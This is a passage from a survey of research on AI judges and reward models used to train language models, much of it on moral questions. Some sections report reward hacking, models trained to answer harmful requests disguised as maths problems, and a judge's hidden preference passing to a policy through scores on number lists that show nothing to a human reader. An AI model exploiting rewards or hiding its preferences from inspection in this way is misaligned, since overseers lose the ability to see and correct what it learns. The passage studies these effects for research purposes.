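The experiment has two further limits. Qwen3-235B wrote the rubrics for all three runs, and changing the rubric writer might have affected the results more than changing the judge did. The researchers also left moral dilemmas out of the comparison of judges, although they had tested their main policy on them and its score rose from 50.7 to 56.6.

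Two other studies compared judges by using them to label pairs of answers for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model. For *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) needed a model to label answers from 30 language models. One candidate was a Skywork reward model with eight billion parameters, which scored higher than their prompted Qwen3-235B judge on RewardBench 2, a test of how well models recognise the better answer. In early experiments, however, policies trained on the Skywork model's labels were significantly worse, so the researchers chose the Qwen judge. They give no figures for this comparison and do not explain the result, but it fits Razin and colleagues' finding that a reward model's accuracy on a standard dataset was a poor guide to the policy that training would produce.

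Another result from the same project suggests that the choice of pairs can matter as much as the choice of judge. One labelling method, which used no judge, paired an answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters with one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion, and always labelled the larger model's answer as better. After DPO, this method raised the average score on four benchmarks by 0.137, compared with 0.111 when the judge scored all 30 answers and the program paired the best with the worst. The two methods also trained on different answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the judge. The method without a judge did much worse when the researchers replaced DPO with two similar algorithms.

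Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, found that the judge with the better benchmark score also produced the better policy. They built a 32-billion-parameter judge called RISE, which scored 92.7 on the original RewardBench, compared with 86.7 for GPT-4o. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt from one policy, then used each judge in a knockout tournament to pick the two best and two worst answers for DPO. The policy's score on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark scored out of 10, rose from 7.20 to 7.40 with GPT-4o's labels and to 7.60 with RISE's. GPT-4o did the final scoring, so any bias towards its own judgements should have favoured the policy trained on its labels.

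RISE's overall lead of 0.20 on AlignBench is uncertain. It led by 0.02 on the language part and 0.11 on the reasoning part, so an ordinary average of the two could not give a lead above 0.11. Yu and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

These three studies leave it unclear when a better judge trains a better policy. In one, using a much smaller judge made little difference. A higher benchmark score went with worse policies in another and with a better policy in the third. None of the studies was mainly about ethics, where even competent judges may disagree.

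### Moral training with a substitute judge

Training on moral questions often involves a substitution for practical reasons. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, trained policies on MoReBench, a benchmark of moral dilemmas with rubrics written by people. The benchmark's standard judge is OpenAI's GPT-5, which decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Some criteria describe things a good answer should do and others describe faults. The reward is

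(weight of good criteria met / weight of all good criteria) − (weight of faults found / weight of all faults),

so it runs from −1 to 1. Asking GPT-5 for these verdicts throughout training would have cost too much. The researchers therefore had GPT-5 grade a varied set of answers and trained Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, to reproduce its verdicts. This small copy then supplied the rewards.

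The copy was a fair substitute for GPT-5 on the benchmark's everyday dilemmas, where the two agreed 87.07% of the time. It was a poor one on questions that ask for reasoning within a particular moral theory, such as utilitarianism or care ethics, where they agreed 69.21% of the time. If each judge passed half of all criteria, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and the two agreement rates would correspond to kappas of about 0.74 and 0.38.

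The policies improved about equally on the everyday dilemmas and the theory questions. With the most successful algorithm, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 0.37 to 0.67 on the dilemmas and from 0.45 to 0.76 on the theory questions. The gain on the theory questions is hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues introduce the copy as the model that evaluates responses, and if it also gave the final scores, the policy may have gained some of its improvement by learning the copy's mistakes. They didn't train a policy on GPT-5's own verdicts for comparison, so their results don't show what the substitution changed.

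They did keep the copy fixed while changing the training algorithm. The same Qwen model scored between 0.51 and 0.67 on the everyday dilemmas, depending on which of five algorithms trained it. If a comparison of judges also changed the algorithm, readers could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the judge.

Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues (2026), in *Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, did use two sources of moral reward. Their policy was Flan-T5-XL, an older Google model, and they trained a separate copy of it for each of the five parts of the ETHICS dataset. In the distilled version, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled pairs of moral justifications, and a reward model with 410 million parameters learned from the labels. In the direct version, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS scored the policy's answers itself. The researchers then measured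 how often the policy's moral choices matched the human labels in ETHICS, and compared this with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on correct examples:

| Part of ETHICS | Original model | Supervised fine-tuning | Distilled reward model | GPT-OSS as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 52.0% | 62.7% | 52.3% | 51.3% |
| Virtue ethics | 55.5% | 78.6% | 56.4% | 56.6% |
| Utilitarianism | 33.3% | 96.9% | 32.2% | 33.6% |
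| Deontology | 51.2% | 48.5% | 51.9% | 51.4% |
| Justice | 57.9% | 61.5% | 59.5% | 57.0% |

The highest figure, 96.9%, is probably inflated, because the position of the correct answer in the utilitarian data revealed which answer was correct. Training with either kind of AI feedback left the policy within about 1.5 percentage points of the original model, and the two resulting policies never differed by more than 2.5 points. When training fails with both judges, the policies will look alike whatever the judges' values are, so these results don't show that the source of the moral verdicts hardly matters.

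Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues blame a mismatch between demanding rewards and a weak policy. Both reward sources gave low scores, between 0 and 0.3 out of 1, even to well-reasoned answers. The researchers suggest that this led to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits flaws in the reward without improving its answers. Low scores alone would not cause this, because training depends on the differences between answers' scores.

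The trained reward models' comparisons are also evidence against reward hacking, at least in the distilled version. These models preferred the policies trained on their rewards to the supervised policies in only 15% to 49% of comparisons. A policy that had learned to exploit its reward model should have won most of them. The results look more like a failure of optimisation, in which the policy did not learn to obtain high reward.

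Some of the rewards were also questionable. The trained reward models ranked only about 6% of the test pairs for justice and about 29% of those for virtue ethics in the order the researchers expected. The researchers report the reversed figures, 93.75% and 71.10%, arguing that the supposedly worse answers were more detailed. If so, these reward models may have learned to reward detail.

### Changing the judge's instructions

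A developer can also keep the same judge and change its instructions. *It's Just a Small Weapon* describes training OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution. The model first learned from documents about the constitution and from example answers, then underwent 60 steps of GRPO in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each answer against the constitution.

The experiment used three constitutions with the same five rules, including rules to be honest, avoid serious harm and prefer certain cheeses. The constitutions differed mainly in the reasons given for the rules. The first gave no reasons, the second stated that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other rules from a duty to support American interests. After training, all three models, one for each constitution, nearly always chose the listed cheeses. When the researchers asked why, the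 second model cited its constitution and the third cited benefits to America.

The researchers then trained the models to break their rules, for instance by rewarding them for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. The three constitutions made little difference to how readily the models learned this, or to how they did on later tests of honesty and misbehaviour. Models trained with the same judge but differently justified rules behaved much alike, though they explained themselves differently. The constitutions also shaped the documents and examples used in the earlier stages, so the experiment changed more than the judge's instructions.

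Changing what the judge rewarded had a clearer effect. During the training on harmful requests, another judge rewarded helpfulness on the remaining prompts. When the researchers replaced the helpfulness reward with one for following the constitution on some of those prompts, the models ended up giving harmful answers to 65% of the rewritten requests. Without this change, the models gave harmful answers about as often as a model that had never learned a constitution.

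AMULED supports the same conclusion. When the prompt asked GPT-4o-mini to behave as a moral agent but named no moral perspective, the robot entered more sleeping babies' squares and fewer crying babies' squares than under any of the five perspectives. In the driving world, GPT-4o-mini favoured staying in lane when given the consequentialist prompt, so that agent rescued fewer grandmothers than those trained from other perspectives. These instructions changed which actions earned a high reward, whereas the three constitutions gave different reasons for rewarding the same behaviour.

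### How many trainings stand behind each result

Two trainings with the same judge do not produce identical policies, so a comparison of judges needs several trainings for each. Most of these studies report only one:

| Study | What changed | Moral task? | Repeated trainings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubey and colleagues | Language model acting as judge | Yes | None described; 50 test episodes per agent |
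| Zhang and colleagues (*QUBRIC*) | Model applying fixed rubrics | No | None reported for the swap |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Reward model or prompted judge as labeller | No | Not for this comparison |
| Yu and colleagues | Model labelling pairs | No | None reported |
| Zhang and colleagues (GPT-5 copy) | Training algorithm, with one judge | Yes | None reported |
| Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues | Distilled reward model or direct judge | Yes | None reported for policies |
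| *It's Just a Small Weapon* | Reasons given for the rules | Partly | Yes, for the training that rewarded rule-breaking |

Only two of the seven studies trained policies on moral verdicts from more than one source. AMULED changed the prompted language model and kept the method the same. The other study changed both the model and the method of feedback, and its training failed. AMULED's 50 test episodes show how much a single trained agent's results vary between episodes, but not how much results would vary between agents trained with the same judge.

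Melikidze and colleagues measured this kind of variation, but not for their comparison of judges. They repeated DPO training with five random seeds and found that the average benchmark score had a standard deviation of 0.003. With SimPO, a related algorithm, it was 0.015. If single training runs have a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of √2 · *s*, and a real effect should be about twice that to stand out. This gives a threshold of roughly 0.008 for DPO, which the researchers also used, and 0.042 for SimPO. A difference of 1.5 points out of 100 between two judges, like the largest one on *QUBRIC*'s hard prompts, would stand out from the variation measured for DPO but not from that for SimPO. Nobody has published the corresponding figure for AMULED's agents.

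## Values a judge carries over from its own training

Two judges given the same instructions, or trained on the same preference data, can still differ in values because each started as a language model with its own tendencies. Training a reward model on preference pairs only adjusts a network that has already learned from far more text, and a prompted judge doesn't get even this adjustment.

A judge's tendencies can affect the policy openly, when the judge scores some kinds of answer higher than another judge would. They can also affect it through the judge's scores for text unrelated to those tendencies, such as lists of numbers.

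### Scoring every one-word answer

A reward model will score any answer, so researchers can probe its values by choosing what to score. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, scored every one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is the unit of text a language model works with, such as a word, part of a word, an emoji or a piece of computer code. Models built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 about 128,000. Scoring them all, a method called exhaustive token search, guarantees finding the one-token answers that a model scores highest and lowest.

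The researchers tested ten public reward models that did well on RewardBench. One developer had trained two of them on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest, followed closely by "wonder" and "hope". The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code. Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". The researchers suspect that such words appear in preference data mainly in rejected answers. A policy trained on these scores might learn to avoid mentioning the groups.

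The ten models then ranked more than 7,000 things, people and concepts that visitors to a website had compared in pairs. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between two models was 0.55, which means they ordered about 78% of pairs the same way. Between a model and the visitors it was 0.29, which means they agreed on about 65% of pairs. Some disagreement with the visitors is to be expected, because they were not a representative sample and saw pictures of the items. The disagreement between models is more of a problem, because developers often treat highly rated reward models as interchangeable.

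### Agency words and communion words

The contrast between love and freedom was based on one question put to two models. In 2026 Christian and colleagues tested it on all ten reward models with 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. To reduce computation, they scored words from two lists compiled by psychologists instead of the whole vocabulary. The first list, the Big Two, covers agency (individual goals, as in "freedom", "success" and "ability") and communion (relationships, as in "love", "family" and "friendship"). The second, the Moral Foundations Dictionary, covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

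When prompted for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the models were prompted for the worst thing. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread around them, was 0.40 to 0.43. If the rankings in both groups followed bell curves, a random ranking from the higher group would be higher than a random ranking from the lower group about 61% of the time.

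The Llama-based models favour agency only in comparison with the Gemma-based models. On average, their ten highest-scoring tokens included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while those of the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words.

On the second list, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher for the positive prompts, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher under both kinds of prompt. If a reward model rates "authority" highly as both the best and the worst thing, the ratings don't show that it values authority, because it may just give that word high scores. The 2025 study found a similar pattern with common words,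 which most of the ten models tended to score higher whichever question the words answered.

The ten models differed in size as well as in base model. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while all six Llama-based models had eight billion or fewer. In the 2025 data, the choice of base model on its own accounted for 27% of the variation in how similarly two reward models ranked tokens, but most of that could also be accounted for by their positions on the RewardBench leaderboard. To show that the base model was responsible, the researchers had to examine the base models themselves and then train new reward models under equal conditions.

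### The same difference in the base models

If a reward model inherits its bias from its base model, the base model should show that bias before any preference training. Christian and colleagues computed the probability that Gemma 2 (two billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (three billion) assigned to each of 82 agency and communion nouns as an answer to the same prompts. For the best thing, Llama ranked agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher, and both differences again reversed for the worst thing. Both the instruction-tuned versions and the pretrained versions, which had only learned to continue text, showed this pattern, so at least part of the difference dates from pretraining.

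A second test asked what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. As an earlier section explained, the log ratio of two models' probabilities can serve as such a reward. The raw ratio has a practical problem, though. Suppose Gemma gives a meaningless token a probability of 10⁻¹² and Llama gives it 10⁻⁸. The log ratio is 9.2, far above the 1.8 for a word that rises from 10% to 60%, although neither model would ever write the token. The researchers therefore weighted the ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

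score(y) = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p),

where p is Gemma's probability for y and q is Llama's. The word now scores 0.63 and the meaningless token practically nothing. To check the measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words related to authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". The measure recovered all ten as its highest-scoring tokens.

On the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score of the roughly 85,500 tokens the two models share. "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. The researchers then compared each of three Gemma 2 models with each of seven Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap tended to grow with model size. The contrast is therefore not limited to small models, though this test used only one question.

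### Reward models that differ only in their base

For the controlled test, the researchers trained reward models built from Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, again with three and two billion parameters respectively. Both had the same data, number of passes through it and other settings. The researchers trained one model of each kind on Skywork, a dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs, and others on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from another dataset, Unified Feedback. They saved the Skywork models every 1,000 steps and ran the full token search on each saved version.

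The gap between the Skywork models was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first 4,000 of 9,578 steps, by which time each model had been trained on most of the pairs once, and then stayed roughly constant. Preference training moved the two models towards each other, but not far enough to close the gap. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision".

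More data helped, and it made little difference which dataset the preference pairs came from. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to reduce the difference between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models. That amount was not always enough. When the researchers built a third reward model on Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, it favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the Llama-based model did not narrow during training on Skywork, and it remained at the largest amount of data. Reward models from the developer of the "LOVE" and "freedom" models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 preference pairs. That developer's training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its biases.

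Each condition appears to use a single training run. The direction of the bias is well supported, because it appears in the public reward models, the base models and the new reward models. The amount of data needed to remove the bias is much less certain.

### From single words to moral judgements

A moral judge usually scores a paragraph or a record of what an agent did, rarely a one-word answer, so a reward model's scores for isolated words may be a poor guide to its moral judgements. A preference for the word "love", for example, doesn't establish that a reward model would give a higher score to a white lie. Some of the scores are also plainly odd. In the ranking test, one Llama-based model ranked "Sports bra" as the greatest thing ever, and another ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first. The 2025 study did find similar patterns in longer phrases, but it produced these through an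 automated search for high-scoring strings, and they were not realistic answers either.

For the controlled runs, the researchers also used small models from two families released in 2024 and tested a third family less thoroughly. They measured only agency and communion, and removing a bias on another dimension might take more or less data. They did not identify which part of pretraining caused the difference or how it persists inside the network. They also did not train policies with the reward models, so they inferred the effect on behaviour from the highest-scoring tokens.

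There is some evidence about trained policies. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied a trade-off much like the one behind white lies. In their scenarios, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The expert's real opinion is somewhere between one and five stars, and the language model chooses what the expert would say from eight phrases. The researchers explained the choices with a formula from psychology,

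utility = ω₁ · informativeness + ω₂ · kindness + ω₃ · self-presentation,

and estimated the three weights. Self-presentation is the value of being seen to strike a particular balance between honesty and kindness.

In one study, researchers trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on two preference datasets with two algorithms, in all eight combinations. The largest changes in the weights came in the first quarter of training. The choice of the policy's base model seemed to influence the weights more than the dataset or the algorithm did. The study shows that a policy's initial values can outlast preference training, and Christian and colleagues show that a reward model's can too.

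A KL penalty keeps the policy close to its own base model, while the reward pulls it towards the values of the reward model's base. In RLAIF there may be a third influence, because the judge that labelled the pairs may come from another model family. A developer who changes only the labelling judge leaves the other two influences in place.

### A preference hidden in scores for numbers

The biases described so far affect what the judge rewards. If a reward model scores "freedom" above "love", anyone can see this by comparing the scores. Research on subliminal learning has found a less visible way for models to pass on preferences. In the original experiments, a language model that preferred some animal wrote lists of numbers, and another model trained on those lists acquired the same preference. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) extends these experiments to models without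 chat training.

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) showed that a judge can pass on a preference without writing any of the training text. A neutral policy wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. The judge was a copy of the same Qwen model with instructions saying, for example, that it loved cats. The researchers compared each list's probability under these instructions with its probability under neutral ones. The list that gained most became the preferred answer, and the one that gained least became the rejected answer. After DPO on these pairs, the policy's preference for cats rose relative to a control, and it fell when the researchers swapped the labels. The effect was weaker for pandas, and the results across animals were not fully consistent.

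Subtracting the neutral probability isolates the judge's bias, but an ordinary training run would not include this step. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, therefore tested whether a hidden preference could survive in a judge's full score during GRPO. They trained two policies, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters and Qwen3 with 1.7 billion. The policy wrote lists of invented words or numbers such as 3.14, and the judge scored eight lists at a time. A list that contained either animal's name or broke the format got the lowest score in its group.

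The judge was a copy of the policy's starting model. The researchers gave it a favourite animal either through its instructions ("You love elephants…") or by fine-tuning it. Its score for a list was the log probability that it would have written that list itself. Most judges described in earlier sections instead answer a question about quality or ethics, so the results may not fully apply to them.

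A policy changes during training for many reasons unrelated to animals, so Kim and Choi trained policies in pairs. Both members of a pair started from the same weights and used the same prompts, but their judges preferred different animals. The researchers then measured

B = average of log P(first animal) − log P(second animal)

over 40 questions about preferences, and computed

S = ½ · (change in B with the first judge − change in B with the second judge).

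In one set of eight pairs, one judge preferred sloths and the other preferred lemurs. On average, B fell by 0.59 with the sloth judge and by 0.77 with the lemur judge, so S was 0.09. Both policies moved towards lemurs, but the policy trained with the sloth judge moved less. Without the lemur judge for comparison, the sloth judge would have seemed to push its policy towards lemurs.

### Seventeen cells out of 48

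The experiment had 48 cells, combining two policies, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Kim and Choi dropped two cells before training because the starting policy wrote too few valid lists, and trained between 8 and 28 pairs of policies in each of the other 46. In 17 cells, the policies' preference moved in the judge's direction at a false-discovery rate of 5%, meaning that on average at most about 5% of such findings should be flukes. Six of the 17 used lists of numbers, which cannot contain letters from an animal's name.

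Another cell narrowly missed at 5.6%, but the researchers count it too because their criterion allowed 10%. The cells share policies and questions, so their results are not independent. A stricter correction that allows for any such dependence leaves ten of the 18 established, even with the 10% criterion. In one cell the policy at first wrote words such as "squishy" and "slithery", which hint at slugs, but the other 17 remain established if that cell is excluded. The experiment did not detect the effect in the remaining 28 cells, but this does not show that the effect is absent there.

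The effects were small. The average S in the 18 cells was 0.035, which changes the relative probability of the two names by a factor of about 1.07. If one policy gave both names the same probability, the other would favour its judge's animal by about 52 to 48. Changes in the policies' written answers were harder to find. Sampled answers shifted in two of the 12 cells tested, by less than one percentage point each, and neither shift remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

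### The four stages

Kim and Choi divide the process into emission, absorption, transfer and behaviour. It can fail at any of these stages.

Emission means that a judge's preferred animal affects its scores. In 45 of the 46 cells, scores differed more between judges that preferred different animals than between versions of a judge that preferred the same one. When scoring invented words, each judge tended to favour strings that shared letters with its animal's name. When scoring numbers, judges favoured larger or smaller values depending on their animal, but this bias was unrelated to the animal's real size.

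Absorption depends on the policy as well. The judge has to favour lists whose reinforcement also happens to make its animal more probable. To a first approximation, one training step changes S in proportion to

sum of d(y) · k(y) over the lists y,

where d(y) is half the difference between the advantages that the two judges give a list, and k(y) is how much reinforcing the list raises B. Suppose d is 0.1 for one list and −0.1 for another. If k is 2 and −2, the sum is 0.4 and the preference moves. If k is 2 for both, the sum is zero, although the judges disagree just as much. In the 35 cells where the researchers could average over several versions of the judge, absorption measured before training correlated with the final S at 0.49.

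Transfer builds up from these small pushes over 80 training steps. The pushes don't simply add up, because the policy keeps writing different lists and the match between d and k can weaken or even reverse. To test the cause directly, the researchers split each score into the average of the two judges' scores and the part on which the judges differed. When they trained on the average alone in two cells, the transfer disappeared, although the policies moved about as far from their starting point as before. The part on which the judges differed made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance. Replacing scores with ranks made no detectable difference, so the order of the eight lists was enough to transfer the preference.

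The last stage is behaviour, where the shift has to reach an answer the policy would give. In one cell, it reached "Warbler", the capitalised singular that begins a direct answer, and sampled choices moved slightly. The sloth and lemur cell had a larger S, but the shift did not reach the capitalised singular form and the choices stayed the same.

It's doubtful that what transfers is a preference in the ordinary sense. Changing "You love" to "You hate" left the judge's bias towards certain numbers largely intact. Transfer appeared in five of the six trained cells with "love", in three with "hate" and in two when the instructions said only that the judge had read about the animal. Much of the effect seems to come from naming the animal in the instructions, and less from the stated attitude.

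### When the judge is a different model

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with a Qwen judge scoring the Llama policy and a Llama judge scoring the Qwen policy. Emission was still present in 45 of the 46 cells, but they did not establish transfer in any of them. The precision-weighted average of S fell from 0.016 to 0.002. They also trained 16 combinations with eight-billion-parameter judges and did not establish transfer in any, including the eight in which the judge came from the policy's own family.

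These judges' scores contained the animal bias, but it fell on different lists. When judges using two different models scored the same lists, the animal's effects on their scores correlated at no more than 0.12. What the policy absorbed therefore depended on both its own model and the judge's, and even a larger model from the same family was too different. This comparison has less statistical power than the main experiment because it used only eight pairs of policies per cell. On matched cells and seeds, judges using the policy's own model still gave clearly more transfer when the researchers weighted cells by precision, but with equal weights the interval for the difference just included zero.

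In a follow-up, the judge was told that it loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, and the paired judge that it loved being polite, gentle or neutral. The policies again wrote only invented words or numbers. After 80 steps, the policy's description of its own manner had shifted in six of 12 cells, towards the judge's stated preference in four and away from it in two. The clearest case was a Qwen policy that moved towards calling itself harsh. The shifts changed the policy's choice of description by at most one percentage point. These manners are closer to moral traits than a fondness for sloths is, but the test covered only how the policies described themselves, not how they treated anyone.

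The two mechanisms need different checks. Researchers can detect an inherited bias by comparing the judge's scores for answers that express different values, and the bias can matter whenever the policy writes such answers. In Kim and Choi's experiment, someone reading the number lists would find nothing about animals or harshness. Even the judges' scores only slightly favour some numbers and letters over others, and the effect of this depends on the policy being trained. A judge with a hidden preference of this kind could also give good verdicts on every moral test case.

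A judge built on the same base model as the policy would tend to reinforce values the policy already has. Kim and Choi established hidden transfer only for this kind of judge. Using a judge from another model family seems to weaken that transfer, but it brings that family's values into the reward.

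## Measuring how far models disagree on moral questions

Giving several models the same cases and counting how often their verdicts differ takes much less compute than training a policy with each model as the judge. But the count is easy to misread because chance, the wording of the question and the choice of cases all affect it.

### From raw agreement to kappa

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used language models to judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. The researchers generated more than 410,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user asks for a thrilling story, with no moral lesson, about two 14-year-old shoplifters. Five OpenAI models answered a sample of the requests. Three judges (Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) then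 each read the complete spec, the request and an answer, and labelled the answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. The researchers counted non-compliant and ambiguous answers as flagged.

Across 5,000 answers, Claude flagged 48.1% and o3 flagged 35.5%. The two gave the same verdict on 67.5% of the answers, which is their raw agreement. Some of that would happen by chance. If each judge kept its flag rate but flagged answers at random, both would flag an answer with probability 0.481 × 0.355, or 0.171, and both would pass it with probability 0.519 × 0.645, or 0.335. They would therefore agree 50.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

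κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.675 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) = 0.34.

The same calculation for the other pairs gives:

| Judges | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% | 50.6% | 0.34 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 50.5% | 0.44 |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 53.9% | 0.50 |

Fleiss' kappa can measure agreement among three or more judges. It compares the average agreement between pairs of judges, here 72%, with the agreement expected by chance. Across all three judges, 40% of judgements were flags, so chance agreement is 0.4² + 0.6², or 52%. Fleiss' kappa is therefore (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.42.

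Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the pooled verdicts were assigned at random. It works with missing verdicts and with graded scores as well as yes-or-no verdicts. For Claude and o3 it is 1 − 0.325/0.487, or 0.33. This is slightly below Cohen's kappa because pooling the verdicts counts a difference in strictness as disagreement.

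These statistics do not show what kind of disagreement there is. The published rates imply that Claude alone flagged 22.5% of the answers and o3 alone flagged 9.9%, so Claude is not simply stricter than o3. If it were, it would flag everything o3 flagged and some more, and the two would agree on 87.4% of answers. GRPO's standardisation would not cancel this two-way disagreement, because the two judges would rank an answer that only Claude flagged and one that only o3 flagged in opposite orders.

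### One rule, two readings

In one of the disputed cases, a parent asks for a homeschool science curriculum that prepares children for college but avoids evolution and climate change. The answer gives a detailed outline that omits both. The o3 judge passed it because it contained no scientific falsehoods. Claude flagged it because leaving out two well-established theories conflicted with the spec's requirement of factual accuracy. Both judges considered the omission, but they disagreed about whether a selective account can be accurate, which the rule does not settle. In the formula from the first section, they differed in the standard they applied (v), not in their understanding (u).

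Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to differences in interpretation rather than oversight. Neither judge was always stricter. When a user asked how a bank's loan algorithm works, o3 flagged the answer for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice, but Claude passed it.

When judges disagree this much, the rule for combining their verdicts has a large effect. Among the requests on which the OpenAI models' answers differed most, all five answers failed for 9.7% of requests by majority vote, and for 49.4% if a flag from any one judge was enough to fail an answer. The researchers had sought out difficult requests, so judges would probably agree more often on ordinary ones.

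### When one verdict is much more common

Raw agreement is most misleading when judges give nearly every answer the same verdict. Two judges that each flag a random 5% of answers agree 90.5% of the time, but their kappa is 0. A developer screening for rare moral violations could therefore report 90% agreement between judges whose verdicts are unrelated.

Kappa reveals this problem, but kappas from datasets with different flag rates are hard to compare. If the same two judges agreed on 96% of answers, their kappa would be 0.58. If each flagged half the answers, the same level of agreement would give a kappa of 0.92. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) gives an example from a test of advice written by language models. For one of the models, two judges' yes-or-no verdicts had a kappa of 0.54 but a score of 0.78 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic less sensitive to imbalance between yes and no verdicts.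 Publishing the flag rates and raw agreement, as the stress test did, lets readers calculate whichever statistic they need.

A large gap between raw agreement and kappa can also arise when the two are calculated on different sets of items. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on general tasks. On MT-Bench, where human experts had compared pairs of answers, the better judges matched the experts about 85% of the time but had kappas of only about 0.48. The researchers attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance cannot explain all of it. If the three verdicts (A, B or a tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be about a third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The 85% figure leaves out the pairs that the experts called ties, and the kappa apparently includes them, so ties probably account for much of the gap.

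### Flip rates and the noise floor

A flip rate is how often a verdict changes when one thing is changed. It is hard to interpret without a noise floor, which is how often the verdict changes when the same test is repeated. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured both on 2,939 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a conflict. Four models chose among five verdicts: the narrator was to blame, the other party was, everyone was, no one was, or more information was needed. A fifth model rewrote each dilemma in 11 ways meant to preserve the underlying conflict, and two reviewers who checked 100 of the rewrites found that all 100 preserved it.

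Some edits were trivial, such as adding a remark about the weather. Others changed the viewpoint by retelling the story in the third person or by removing the forum's jargon from the first-person account.

| Model | Noise floor | Surface edits | Change of viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
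| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

The researchers conclude that surface edits have little effect beyond noise. This slightly understates the effect, because the noise floor counts a case if any of three repeats differed from the others, while the flip rate compares a single new verdict with the most common of those three. For a case whose verdict varies between two options, noise alone would produce a flip rate between one third and two thirds of this noise floor, or about 3% to 6% on average. Surface edits therefore probably do change a few verdicts. The effect is clearest for GPT-4.1, whose flip rate is above even the unadjusted floor. Changing the viewpoint produces a flip rate far above the floor for every model.

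Flips were most common when a model's verdict already varied between repeats. A third group of edits, which added hints about who was to blame, flipped 10.8% of verdicts. In one dilemma, the narrator had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one in the original version, but three blamed him when his closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Some of the flips in this group may be reasonable, since the narrator's attitude is arguably relevant.

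A judge model can give consistent answers and still judge badly. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly repeatable, scoring 0.992 out of 1. Yet it favoured one position, choosing the answer there about 69% of the time even though every pair appeared in both orders. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a judge's scores did not change at all between runs, which gave a reliability of 1.000 and would have done so however bad the judge was. Repeating a fixed prompt measures only the randomness in generating an answer, not the effect of the prompt's wording.

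### Is it the model or the prompt?

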